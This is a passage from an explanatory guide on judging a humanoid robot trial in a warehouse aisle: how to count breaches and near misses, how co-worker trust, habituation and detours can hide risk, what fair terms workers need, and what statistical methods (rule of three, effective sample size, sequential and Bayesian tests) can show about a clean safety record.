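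Two breaches in 42 minutes near people come to about 2.9 an hour. The rate per running hour is only 0.29 because the aisle was empty for most of that time. The breach at 09:52 counts even though a remote operator was driving, because the bound covers the robot's movement whoever controls it. Retraining the policy would not have prevented that breach, but a console that enforces the speed limit would have. At 12:17 the policy was in control, and the video shows that the picker had been within 3 metres for four seconds, long enough for the robot to have slowed down. The site has agreed to add a second aisle only after a set number of encounters without a breach, and that count now goes back to zero.

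The near misses need a quicker decision. In the first two, a picker leaned past the robot to reach a trolley. At 13:05 the picker was standing still when the robot turned towards her, and nobody can find a reason in the video or the command log. The robot kept to the bound, with a margin of 5 centimetres, but under the rules for an unexplained near miss, ordinary staff must still stay out of aisle 4 until somebody finds the cause.

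Six of the eight needless stops happened between 08:10 and 08:40, when low sun came through the loading door. Fitting a blind to the door is a better first remedy than making the detector less sensitive. The unknown stop happened while the ceiling cameras were off. The robot reported a person, but there is no data from another instrument to confirm it. The 12 minutes without cameras should be left out of both the time near people and the time without breaches. If the cameras fail again during busy periods, the supervisor should pause the robot until they work.

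The two remaining pauses happened when one picker pressed the stop at 11:20 and another pressed it at 13:40. Each time there was no breach, no near miss and more than a metre of margin. The logs contain nothing that would explain either pause, so the supervisor has to ask the pickers why they pressed the stop.

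## What co-workers notice and how they change

Suppose the supervisor talks to both pickers the next morning. The one who pressed the stop at 11:20 had heard a grinding noise from the robot's knee. The other had watched the robot turn towards a colleague at 13:05, and he paused it at 13:40 because he didn't want it behind his back. An engineer can inspect the knee, but the second pause reflects a change in the picker that the robot's conduct caused.

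Co-workers are the people at risk and the robot's closest observers, but their own behavior is also part of what the trial measures. A picker who learns to keep out of the robot's way reduces the number of breaches, just as better software would.

### Trust that matches the robot

Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a robot and what it can do. A site can measure it by asking a picker, for example, how many times in 100 starts the robot lights its warning lamp before it moves. If she says 100 but the logs record 90, her trust is ten points too high, and she may step in front of a robot she thinks is parked.

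People who trust a robot too much tend to stand closer and check on it less, while those who trust it too little press the stop button when nothing is wrong or take a longer route to avoid the robot. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* links misaligned trust to both misuse and disuse. After too many needless stops, the shift lead may ask people to leave the button alone, including those with good reason to press it.

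A single trust score is of little use because a robot may be reliable around someone standing in front of it but not around someone crouching behind a pallet. Trust also goes out of date. A picker who learned in May that the robot slows at the corner will still count on that in June, even if an update has changed how the robot takes corners.

Trust can also change while the robot's ability stays the same. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot in a laboratory on tasks modelled on construction work, and filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire four times per task. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and dropped sharply when it failed. An apology from the robot restored 44% of the lost trust in a delivery task and 38% in an information-gathering task. A maker that adds a spoken apology in an update could therefore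 raise a site's trust scores without making the robot work any better.

### What people notice, and how close they let a robot come

Co-workers can miss a change in the robot's behaviour. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024), 16 people worked beside an industrial robot that adapted to them in only one of two conditions. Fifteen preferred the adaptive version, but some were so absorbed in their task that they never noticed the adaptation. Three mentioned the sound, which was louder and more frightening when the robot did not adapt. If nobody reports a change after an update, that is weak evidence that nothing changed. Asking co-workers about noises may reveal more than asking about movements.

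In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) measured how close people let a humanoid come. The robot walked towards 41 seated people at 0.4 metres per second, and they clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance that still felt comfortable. With its arms down, it stopped an average of 62 centimetres away in a narrow room and 66 in a wider one. With its arms stretched forward, the average was 98 centimetres in both rooms.

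Despite the extra 31 to 36 centimetres, the robot's outstretched hands ended up 9 to 14 centimetres nearer to the person than its torso had been with the arms down. Gao and colleagues measured from the centre of the robot, and its hands reached 45 centimetres in front of its torso. Comfort ratings fell from just over 4 to about 3 on a seven-point scale. A site that tracks how close its staff stand should measure from the nearest part of the robot or its load, and compare only passes in which the robot held the same posture.

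The narrow room had no detectable effect on stopping distance, but 36 of the 41 people felt more constrained by the robot there, so measuring distance alone would not have revealed their discomfort.

These results came from a laboratory, with a robot 1.18 metres tall and people aged about 25 on average, most of whom had never dealt with a robot. According to *SensHRPS* (2025), people often prefer more space around taller or more humanlike robots, so Digit 5 would probably have to stop further away. Comfort is also a poor guide to safety. Even if the robot from the separation example slowed to 0.4 metres per second, it would need about 1.3 metres to stop before a walking person could reach it, which is about twice the distance at which people felt comfortable with the arms down.

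### The evidence from real workplaces

No published study seems to follow the co-workers of a factory humanoid for weeks and measure what they do. The closest work is older or comes from other settings. *Deploying Robots in a Production Environment* reports interviews with ten workers in a semiconductor factory about what they expected before the robots arrived and how they got used to them. Interviews like these can suggest what to measure, but they give no effect sizes.

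There is hardly more evidence from hospitals and care homes. *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics* reviewed research on medical staff's trust in robots and found three studies that met its criteria. One tested a robot in real use at an Estonian nursing clinic, where trust was higher afterwards, but twenty people answered the questionnaire before the trial and only five answered it after. If the staff who disliked the robot didn't answer the second time, trust would appear to rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

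Studies of attitudes have used larger samples. In *New Short Scale to Measure Workers' Attitudes*, Leichtmann, Hartung and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire about mobile cooperative robots, using responses from 355 German manufacturing workers online and 201 workers in the field. A site can use it to find out whether its staff welcome the robot, but not whether they look over their shoulder when it approaches.

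*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a study outside the workplace, followed blind people who used a guide robot over three weeks. One participant learned that when the robot stopped and made small corrective movements, it was looking for a way round an obstacle, so she waited. Another came to leave encounters with other people entirely to the robot. Warehouse staff probably learn a robot's habits in a similar way. If so, an update that changed what those small movements meant would mislead the most experienced staff first.

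### Getting used to the danger

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment* (Kim, Anderson and Ahn, 2021) studied it in virtual reality, with road vehicles rather than robots. Thirty-two people swept a virtual road with a real broomstick while a sweeping vehicle repeatedly drove up behind them and backed away. Each session lasted about 20 minutes unless a vehicle hit the participant first.

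Vehicles hit 24 of the 32 people in the first session. The longer participants worked, the closer the sweeper got before they looked round. Most of those hit said afterwards that the vehicles had seemed to move normally and pose no threat. A week later, vehicles hit 10 of these 24 again, along with 6 of the 8 who had not been hit in the first session.

People hit by a vehicle in the first session looked around much more often in the second. Their average checking rate rose from 0.38 to 0.70, a large effect (Cohen's *d* of 1.22), while the others' rate rose from 0.71 to 0.78. Kim and colleagues attribute the change to the simulated accident. It may partly reflect the fact that the people hit were mostly those who had checked least and so had the most room to improve. The study had no comparison group of inattentive people who had no accident.

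People may also habituate at a different pace in a real workplace than in virtual reality. *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation* notes that people in virtual reality know they are safe, which may make them habituate faster.

A site can use both measures. The checking rate would be the share of passes in which a person looks at the robot before it comes within 3 metres, and the checking distance would be how far away the robot is when the person looks. If either falls from week to week, people are relying more on the robot to avoid them.

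People can look at something without paying attention to it, though. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for defects, some alone and some after a robot arm had apparently checked the boards. The robot's marks were correct for three rounds, but in the fourth it missed five defects. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone, even though both groups searched almost all of each board. A picker may likewise glance at the robot on every pass and still not notice that it has started to turn.

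### When stepping aside hides a breach

People can also adapt by giving way. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) summarises research which found that pedestrians avoid a passing robot more strongly as the sideways gap shrinks. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, describe the "accommodation work" that construction workers, service staff and passers-by do around delivery robots, often without planning to. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of such robots, found human operators quietly following supposedly autonomous machines along their routes, and café staff carrying orders outside to load into the robots.

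In a trial, this help can make a robot look safer than it is. Suppose the robot cuts a corner, and after a fortnight the pickers have learned to step towards the shelves when they hear it coming. The number of close passes falls although the robot's path hasn't changed. To reveal this, the site can calculate how close the robot would have come if the person had kept walking:

$$d_0 = \min_t \lVert r(t) - \hat p(t) \rVert, \qquad Y = d_{\min} - d_0$$

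Here $r(t)$ is the robot's recorded position, and $\hat p(t)$ is where the person would have been if they had kept walking straight at the same speed from the moment they were 4 metres from the robot. $d_0$ is the projected smallest distance between them, $d_{\min}$ is the actual smallest distance, and $Y$ is how much the person's detour added. If a picker passes 0.8 metres from the robot but would have passed at 0.3 metres by walking straight on, the picker's detour added 0.5 metres.

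The following figures are invented. They assume a bound under which the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from anyone it passes.

| | Week 1 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 200 | 200 |
| Actual distance under 0.5 m | 18 | 3 |
| Projected distance under 0.5 m | 24 | 25 |
| Median detour by the person | 0.05 m | 0.35 m |

Breaches fell by more than 80%, but the robot was still on course to come too close about as often as before. A new employee who hasn't learned to step aside would face the same risk that co-workers faced in week 1. The agreement should therefore set a minimum for the projected distance as well as the actual distance.

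The projection may be wrong, because the robot might have swerved if the picker had not already been moving away. The site can check this by running trials with a dummy that keeps going straight. People also turn for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as reaching for a shelf, so the site should first measure their usual detours with the robot parked. Someone who avoids the aisle leaves no pass to analyse, so the site also needs to know how many people used the aisle each day before the robot came.

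### A proposal to act on early warning signs

Experienced workers often react to small signs, such as a slipping foot or a shaky grip, before anything has gone wrong. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, proposes that humanoids do the same. The robot would count these precursors over a short time window and estimate the probability of an accident:

$$P = \frac{1 - e^{-cq}}{1 + e^{-a(m-b)}}, \qquad T = 1 - P$$

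$m$ is the number of kinds of precursor, $q$ is how often they occurred, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that Wen set at 1.6, 2 and 1.2. $T$, called "trust", is the robot's confidence in its own safety, so a co-worker may feel safe while $T$ is close to zero.

The empirical part covers 126 events from research papers, company reports and online videos, in which Wen and one other person identified 241 precursors. Falls onto a person were the most common type of accident, with 18 cases, and startled reactions accounted for 8. In about 73% of the accidents, at least two precursors overlapped within roughly a second.

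The formula has been demonstrated only in simulation, and Wen does not claim to have validated it experimentally. In the simulation, a robot's foot slipped, its torso jerked 0.48 seconds later, and its weight shifted too far sideways at 1.12 seconds. The estimated probability rose from 0.12 to about 0.45 and then to 0.81. The robot is meant to take protective action once $T$ drops below 0.3. This happened only at the third sign, the sideways shift, and the robot then recovered its balance.

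The formula also limits $P$ to at most about 0.17 with one kind of precursor and 0.5 with two, which the demonstration does not show. With these constants, a robot whose only warning sign was a slipping foot would never take protective action, however often the foot slipped. $P$ is also not a measured frequency, because the collection covers only signs that came before a hazard and leaves out slips that led to nothing.

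A site can use the list of precursors without the formula to prompt reports from co-workers. The list includes abrupt starts, late stops, unstable grips and people reaching in quickly, all of which co-workers can see.

### Asking people what they saw

The form that co-workers fill in at the end of each shift should take about two minutes, and it should mainly separate what they saw or heard from what they concluded. A co-worker who writes "It came for me" could be describing a robot that turned 30 degrees towards them and took one step, or one that only moved its head.

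| Sample question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Did the robot do anything today that you didn't expect? Where, and roughly when? | Lets the supervisor find the moment in the logs |
| What exactly did you see or hear? | Observation |
| What did you think it was about to do, and why? | Inference, kept apart from the observation |
| How often did you step aside, wait or go another way because of it? | Adaptation that may hide a breach |
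| Did you help it, for instance by turning a carton? | Help that no count of interventions includes |
| Did it startle you? | Stress that a bound on distance misses |
| Did you want to stop it at any point but decide not to? What held you back? | Pressure not to use the button |
| In 100 starts, how often would the lamp light up first? | Trust calibration |

Co-workers should answer questions before anyone tells them what the logs contain. Stedtler and Leventi note that people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was, which encourages them to blame the victim. A picker who learns that the robot came within 5 centimetres of a breach may wrongly remember expecting it.

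Longer interviews can add detail. *From Metrics to Meaning* (2026), a field experiment with a robot in a shop, is a good model. The researchers interviewed six employees in a private staff room within a week of the trial, and used notes from the shop floor to ask about particular moments. Enthusiasm can still bias the answers. *Conventions and research challenges* cites an experiment in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were excited to be in a study.

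Near-miss reports need a separate channel that is open all day to cleaners, drivers and visitors as well as co-workers. On a shift with two pickers, the time alone can identify who wrote a report, even if names are left out. But without the time, nobody can find the event in the logs. One solution is for a safety representative to keep the original reports, look up the recordings and pass on a description of the robot's conduct without the reporter's name.

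A rise in reports may mean that the robot has got worse or that people have started to trust the channel. The supervisor can tell which by comparing the reports with the near misses that the ceiling cameras recorded. If staff reported 12 of 20 recorded near misses in the first week and 2 of 20 in the sixth, the robot came close just as often, but people were noticing or reporting fewer of them. Reports with no matching entry in the logs are also worth checking, because they may point to something the cameras cannot detect.

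### Fair terms for the people in the trial

Participants in the laboratory study *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) could end their session at any time without penalty. A picker whose job is in aisle 4 cannot leave so easily, so the site should offer equivalent work elsewhere at the same pay.

Staff also need to know what the robot may do, what its signals mean, when its software changes and what the cameras record. Employers often leave them out of earlier decisions. *A blessing or a burden?* (2025) cites a finding by the EU agency Eurofound that top management alone decided to adopt robots, without actively involving employees.

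The right to stop the robot has to cover stops that turn out to be unnecessary. The EU's 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work protects workers who leave a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable. A picker who pauses a robot because of an odd noise could hardly prove that the danger met those conditions. The trial agreement should therefore protect every stop made in good faith, and nobody should have to justify one on the spot. Lost minutes must not count against the picker's own targets, or pickers will not use the right in practice.

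The cameras that measure the robot also record how fast people work and how often they rest. The agreement should limit the recordings to judging the robot, rule out their use for discipline or performance reviews, and set a date for deleting them. Plahl, Katranis and colleagues (2025), in *LiHRA*, argue for lidar, which measures distances with laser light and captures no identifiable images. They tested it in a laboratory with a single robot arm and staged collisions. Lidar is a sensible choice for measuring distances, but anyone with the shift rota could still work out who was standing at conveyor 2.

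The site needs workers' separate consent to train the robot on the recordings. According to Potter, the AEON robots at Volvo's plant in Ghent learn by imitation alongside employees. The site has to ask before training begins, because deleting a video afterwards doesn't remove the influence of the worker's movements on the robot's control policy.

Individual workers have little power to negotiate any of this, but in Germany, works councils have a legal right of co-determination over technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, which would include such cameras. Works councils can also contribute evidence. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, interviewed works councillors and data protection officers as well as operators for its case studies of robots at work.

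The dispute at Hyundai in South Korea suggests that unions may have to fight for a say over robots and for protection from their effects. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that 92% of workers voted in June to authorise a strike, demanding a veto over robots. According to *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими* (2026), Hyundai denied that the dispute was connected to robots, saying that those in its Korean plants were not part of the talks and that it would discuss any wider use with workers' representatives. However, Rzeczpospolita's *Atlas jeszcze nie pracuje, ale już wywołał konflikt w fabrykach Hyundaia* reports that the workers' demands include formal negotiations before humanoids arrive, rules for their use, income protection and retraining.

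The two sides reached a tentative deal in August. Hyundai said they had agreed to "transparently share information on new projects and their implementation processes", according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). This gives the union much less power than a veto would. Hyundai plans to deploy its Atlas humanoids in Georgia in 2028 before expanding their use to other plants, so the union has time to negotiate more specific terms, such as who may stop a robot and who may see the recordings afterwards.

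## How much a clean record proves

If a month passes in aisle 4 with no breach on the ceiling cameras, no reported near miss and no failed stop, that is evidence that the robot stays within its bounds. The strength of that evidence depends on how many chances the robot had to fail, and people tend to overestimate it. The maker will want to call the robot safe, and the site operator will want to open a second aisle.

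### The rule of three

Take a robot that fails to stop properly with probability $p$ each time, independently of its other stops. The chance that it makes $n$ stops without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 1 time in 20. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper limit:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

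The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations. They advise using it for more than 30 cases. For fewer, the exact formula is better. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses the exact formula to show that 20 clean robot trials still allow a failure rate of up to 13.9%, and 50 allow up to 5.8%.

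For the 12 clean stops in the Siemens cell, the formula gives an upper limit of 22% on the failure rate. A robot that fell in one out of five such stops would still have a 7% chance of producing the same record. The 12 trials covered four faults, with three trials each, so the upper limit for any one fault is 63%.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of a clean record would have been at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

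If a failure occurs during testing, more trials are needed to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

### Hours of the right kind

For failures that can happen at any moment, we count hours of operation instead of trials. If dangerous failures occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of $T$ clean hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the upper limit on $\lambda$ is again about $3/T$. Performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, so showing it through operation alone takes about 3 million clean hours. That would take 342 years with one robot running day and night, or almost three and a half years with a hundred.

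That is 46 times the 65,000 hours that Agility Robotics reports for Digit. Even if Digit had no dangerous failures in that time, the record would only support a limit of one dangerous failure per 21,700 hours. Those hours also don't measure the risk of contact with people, because Digit worked behind barriers.

Car makers faced this problem earlier. *Driving to Safety*, a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers in the United States, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

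Waymo's cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that other companies have to report crashes but not miles, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash. The published humanoid trials also leave out how much the robots operated, so their incident rates can't be calculated either.

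A single site can test claims about more common events. The robot in the sample shift spent 42 minutes near people. To show that it breaches a bound less than once in ten hours near people, the site needs 30 such hours without a breach, which would take 43 shifts, or about two months. To show that fewer than 1% of encounters involve a breach, the site needs 299 clean encounters, which would take a week at 63 a shift.

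### Why 4,800 moves may count as 190

Both estimates assume that each encounter is independent, which is rarely true within a shift. A dry floor, clean cameras and an experienced picker help every move that day. *Physical AI* also lists shared set-ups and continuous operation among the reasons robot trials may be correlated.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of trials:

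$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

$N$ is the total number of moves, $m$ is the number per shift, and $\rho$ is the correlation within a shift. $\rho$ is 0 if moves in the same shift are no more alike than moves in different shifts, and 1 if every move in a shift has the same outcome. Ten shifts of 480 moves give $N = 4{,}800$. With a correlation of only 0.05, the denominator is 24.95, so the 4,800 moves give about as much information as 190 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.06% to about 1.6%.

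Adding more moves to those ten shifts would hardly help, because at this correlation ten shifts can never count as more than 200 independent moves. The same 4,800 moves spread over 20 shifts would count as about 370. Short runs on many days, with different staff, loads and weather, therefore provide more evidence than one long run. An uninterrupted run under constant conditions would count as at most 20 independent moves, however long it lasted.

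A spotless record can't be used to estimate the correlation because every shift has the same result, so the site has to use something that varies, such as needless stops. In the sample shift, six of the eight needless stops fell within half an hour of low sun, which suggests strong clustering. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when failures do occur, consecutive ones require more further testing than the same number of scattered ones.

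### Evidence that arrives before an injury

Waiting for injuries is undesirable, and a reasonably safe robot should cause so few that the site would learn almost nothing from them. The alternative is to measure more frequent events and argue that they are linked to harm.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, Bishop (2016) responded to the RAND figures by proposing to count crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags, which driverless cars still have, keep most crashes from killing anyone. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each.

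The same argument about near misses with a humanoid assumes that a stable share of them end in contact. That assumption is less secure than it is for cars, because people usually prevent the contact by stepping back. Suppose one near miss in 500 ends in contact, and an update then makes the robot's legs quieter. People then notice the robot later, when it is closer, and the share rises to one in 100. The site still records three near misses a shift, but contacts are now five times as frequent.

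Near misses also require judgement. If the robot stopped and nobody was hurt, that doesn't show that the stop was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how analysts reconstruct what would have happened without an intervention, and warn that the answer depends on the analysts' model. They also show that logs which record errors without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious. For example, four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four needless stops or four people the robot failed to detect.

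Measuring margins provides evidence from every encounter, including those without a breach. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters the margin fell below 40 centimetres 100 times and below 20 centimetres 10 times. If the pattern continues, it will fall below zero, a breach, about once. This extrapolation assumes that breaches arise in the same way as small margins, only less often. The assumption fails when the robot doesn't detect a person, because it then doesn't slow down at all, and the margin can go from comfortable to negative with no warning in earlier encounters.

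Measurement error can also make the count uncertain. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) counts a simulated run against the system if a harmful event is possible within the numerical error. Under this rule, 200 runs with no possible event support an upper limit of 1.5% on the event rate. A site could apply the same rule when a camera briefly loses sight of a person during an encounter.

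Provoked tests create on purpose what seldom happens by itself. If someone crouches behind a pallet in 2 encounters out of 1,000, the site would need about 2,400 shifts to observe 300 such cases. With a dummy, it could stage them in a few days. The overall breach rate adds up over situations $s$:

$$P(\text{breach}) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{breach} \mid s)$$

If all 300 tests are clean, the robot breaches the bound in at most 1% of these cases, so crouching people add at most 2 breaches per 100,000 encounters. This calculation assumes that the dummy resembles a crouching person, that the site knows how often people crouch, and that its list of situations is complete. The last assumption is the weakest, because the site can't stage situations that nobody has thought of.

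Multiplying several upper limits together also compounds their pessimism beyond the intended 5%, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. The product may still be a usable upper limit, but it is a poor basis for comparing two robots if one robot's calculation multiplies more limits than the other's.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates tests around conditions in which a robot succeeds about half the time. This finds weaknesses efficiently, but the failure rate is high by design and does not estimate the rate on an ordinary shift. A policy passes only if it meets all five thresholds, including at least 92% successful grasps and no collisions. The no-collision threshold means little unless the tester states how many runs it covers.

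Simulation can supply thousands of runs overnight, on the assumption that the simulated robot fails where the real one does. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute checked this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). In two tasks, placing a kiwi and turning a mug upright, the real robots succeeded more often than the simulated ones, contrary to the team's expectation. A shorter time limit in the simulator seemed to explain the gap for the mug, but the gap for the kiwi remained unexplained. In both tasks the simulator underestimated the real robots. Overestimating them would matter more to a supervisor, and only tests on the real robot can reveal that error.

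### Looking at results as they come in

If a supervisor reads the log every Friday and may approve a second aisle each time, each reading is another test. Checking the accumulated data ten times at even intervals with a conventional 5% test raises the chance of at least one false positive to nearly 20%.

Restarting the count after each breach has the same effect. If a robot breaches a bound in 1% of encounters, any given attempt at 299 clean encounters in a row is unlikely to succeed. But if the count restarts after every breach, the robot will reach 299 after about 1,900 encounters on average, or six weeks in aisle 4. A site should therefore restart the count only when the robot has changed.

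Sequential tests solve this by keeping a running score that allows for constant looking. To test whether the breach rate is below 1%, the supervisor can compare how well two rates, 0.2% and 1%, predict each encounter. The score $E$ starts at 1, and after every encounter the supervisor multiplies it:

$$E_n = E_{n-1} \times \begin{cases} 0.998/0.990 \approx 1.008 & \text{if the encounter was clean} \\ 0.002/0.010 = 0.2 & \text{if there was a breach} \end{cases}$$

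If the true rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The supervisor can therefore check after every encounter and approve the claim as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 373 clean encounters, compared with 299 for a test whose length is fixed in advance, and the extra 74 take little more than one shift. Each breach adds another 200 clean encounters. The test only determines when to accept the claim, and the supervisor can still pause the robot at any time.

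Researchers have developed more refined versions for comparing two robots. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine*, had a two-armed robot fold a red towel with an early and a later version of the same policy, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. Sequential tests could have detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials with each version. But when the team compared one policy's success at putting a carrot on a plate under two mixes of distracting objects, 100 trials were not enough to distinguish success rates of 59% and 68%. The team estimates that detecting a gap of this size would take about 500 trials, so an undecided test does not show that two robots are equally good.

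Graded scores can reduce the number of trials needed to reach a decision. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) gave partial credit for progress on a task and needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-length tests. The study drew on more than 4,500 trials with real robots. A supervisor could apply the same test to margins rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But the test compares averages, and a robot's average margin can improve while its closest passes get worse.

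*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several policies at once by running more trials on the pairs that are hard to tell apart, which reduces trials on real robots by up to half. It can use simulation to decide where to begin. A misleading simulation may waste trials but does not raise the chance of a wrong ranking.

The Toyota evaluation shows how much work a fair comparison takes. Barreiros and colleagues ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, with 50 real trials per task, policy and condition. Staff recreated each starting scene by matching the camera's view to a reference image, then ran the policies in random order without knowing which was which. Separate reviewers rechecked about 27% of a larger set of trials and disagreed on success in 2.3% of them. In a workplace trial, too, the person who classifies near misses should not know which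 version was running.

Even so, 50 trials usually leave an uncertainty of 20 to 30 percentage points, and Barreiros and colleagues suspect that many robotics papers measure statistical noise. These experiments also compare success rates, which tend to differ by much more than breach rates do. By the standard formula, a test needs about 1,800 independent encounters with each robot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% breach rate from a 2% one.

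### Adding what engineers already know

Before the first shift, engineers already have test results, component ratings and experience with similar machines, which the calculations so far have left out. Bayesian inference represents this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the trial record. The result gives the probability that the failure rate is below a chosen limit.

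Priors meant to express ignorance can give different results, so evaluators still have to choose between them. After 12 stops without a failure, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of 7.1%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 3.8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends openly using all available knowledge, on the grounds that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

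Engineers can seldom specify a whole distribution, however. They may only be able to state that they are 80% confident that the rate is below some value. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which considers every prior that fits such a partial statement and adopts the one with the least reassuring result. In a simple version, engineers have confidence $\theta$ that the rate is at most $g$, and the site wants to know whether it is below a higher limit $b$. After $T$ clean hours,

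$$P(\lambda \le b) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta e^{-gT}}{\theta e^{-gT} + (1-\theta)e^{-bT}}$$

In the worst case, the favourable probability is exactly at $g$ and the rest is just above $b$. The examples below use $g = b/10$.

| Claim | Clean record | Confidence if engineers began at 50% | Confidence if they began at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one dangerous failure per million hours | 65,000 hours | 51.5% | 90.5% |
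| Less than one breach per ten hours near people | 30 hours near people | 93.7% | 99.3% |

The usual objection to Bayesian safety arguments is that their conclusions depend mostly on the prior. This is plainly true for dangerous failures. The 65,000 hours barely change anyone's mind, so a sceptic and an enthusiast still disagree almost as much as before. The objection is much weaker for breaches, because 30 hours are enough to bring the two within six points of each other.

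*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) presents the influence of the prior as an advantage, because high initial confidence can reduce the testing needed to a feasible amount. In its example, engineers who start at 90% confidence need about 830,000 clean hours to reach 95%, instead of 3 million. That reduction is reasonable if their initial confidence comes from tests that an outsider can check, but not if it comes from the maker's sales team or from years of work behind barriers. The supervisor should ask for the result under at least two priors, one of them chosen by someone who doubts the robot.

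Salako and Muhammad describe a more modest use of a clean record, which Peter Bishop and others have called "confidence bootstrapping". The operator keeps exposure low at first and claims only that the next short period will probably be free of failures. Each clean period then supports a slightly larger one. This suits a trial that admits people in stages, because the operator can take each step without first proving that the robot is permanently safe.

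### A decision to continue, restrict or stop

Suppose that after the two breaches in the sample shift, engineers make the remote console enforce the speed limit and retrain the policy. The supervisor accepts the new version after fresh tests, and ordinary staff return to aisle 4. The record restarts, and after five weeks it looks like this.

| Evidence | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shifts | 25 shifts, 1,575 encounters, no breach | At a correlation of 0.05, about 384 independent encounters. The running score is 22, so the claim of a breach rate below 1% passes. |
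| Injuries | None in 17.5 hours near people | Almost nothing. The upper limit is one injury every six hours. |
| Dummy, upright | 40 new runs, none missed | The robot misses at most 7% of such cases. |
| Dummy, crouching behind a pallet | 20 new runs, 2 missed | The robot misses about 10%, and possibly as many as 28%. |

The site operator points to 25 clean shifts and asks to continue, but the video shows somebody crouching near the robot in only 5 of the 1,575 encounters. A robot that misses one crouching person in ten would get through five such encounters without a miss 59% of the time. The clean record is therefore compatible with the failed dummy tests, which are better evidence about this danger.

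The supervisor decides to restrict the trial, which goes back to the dummy stage under the rule for missed detections. The robot may go on moving bins while a locked gate keeps people out of the aisle, so the site retains some production. Banning crouching would be a weaker remedy, because people crouch when they drop something, usually without thinking about the robot.

The engineers then have to find out why the detector misses crouching people. Once they have changed it, 59 clean runs would put the miss rate below 5%, and 299 would put it below 1%. At two minutes a run, 299 runs take about ten hours, so the site has little reason to stop at 59. If the new detector passes, the volunteers can work in aisle 4 again, and ordinary staff can return after them. A second aisle with different shelves and lighting would need its own dummy tests.

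Continuing without a restriction would have been reasonable if the crouching tests had met that standard from the start. The supervisor should end the trial if the engineers cannot explain the misses, or if the detector fails again after an agreed number of repairs. The supervisor should do so even if nobody has been hurt, because 17.5 hours without an injury are almost no evidence of whether the next hundred will be injury-free.

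## Keeping the verdict valid while the robot learns

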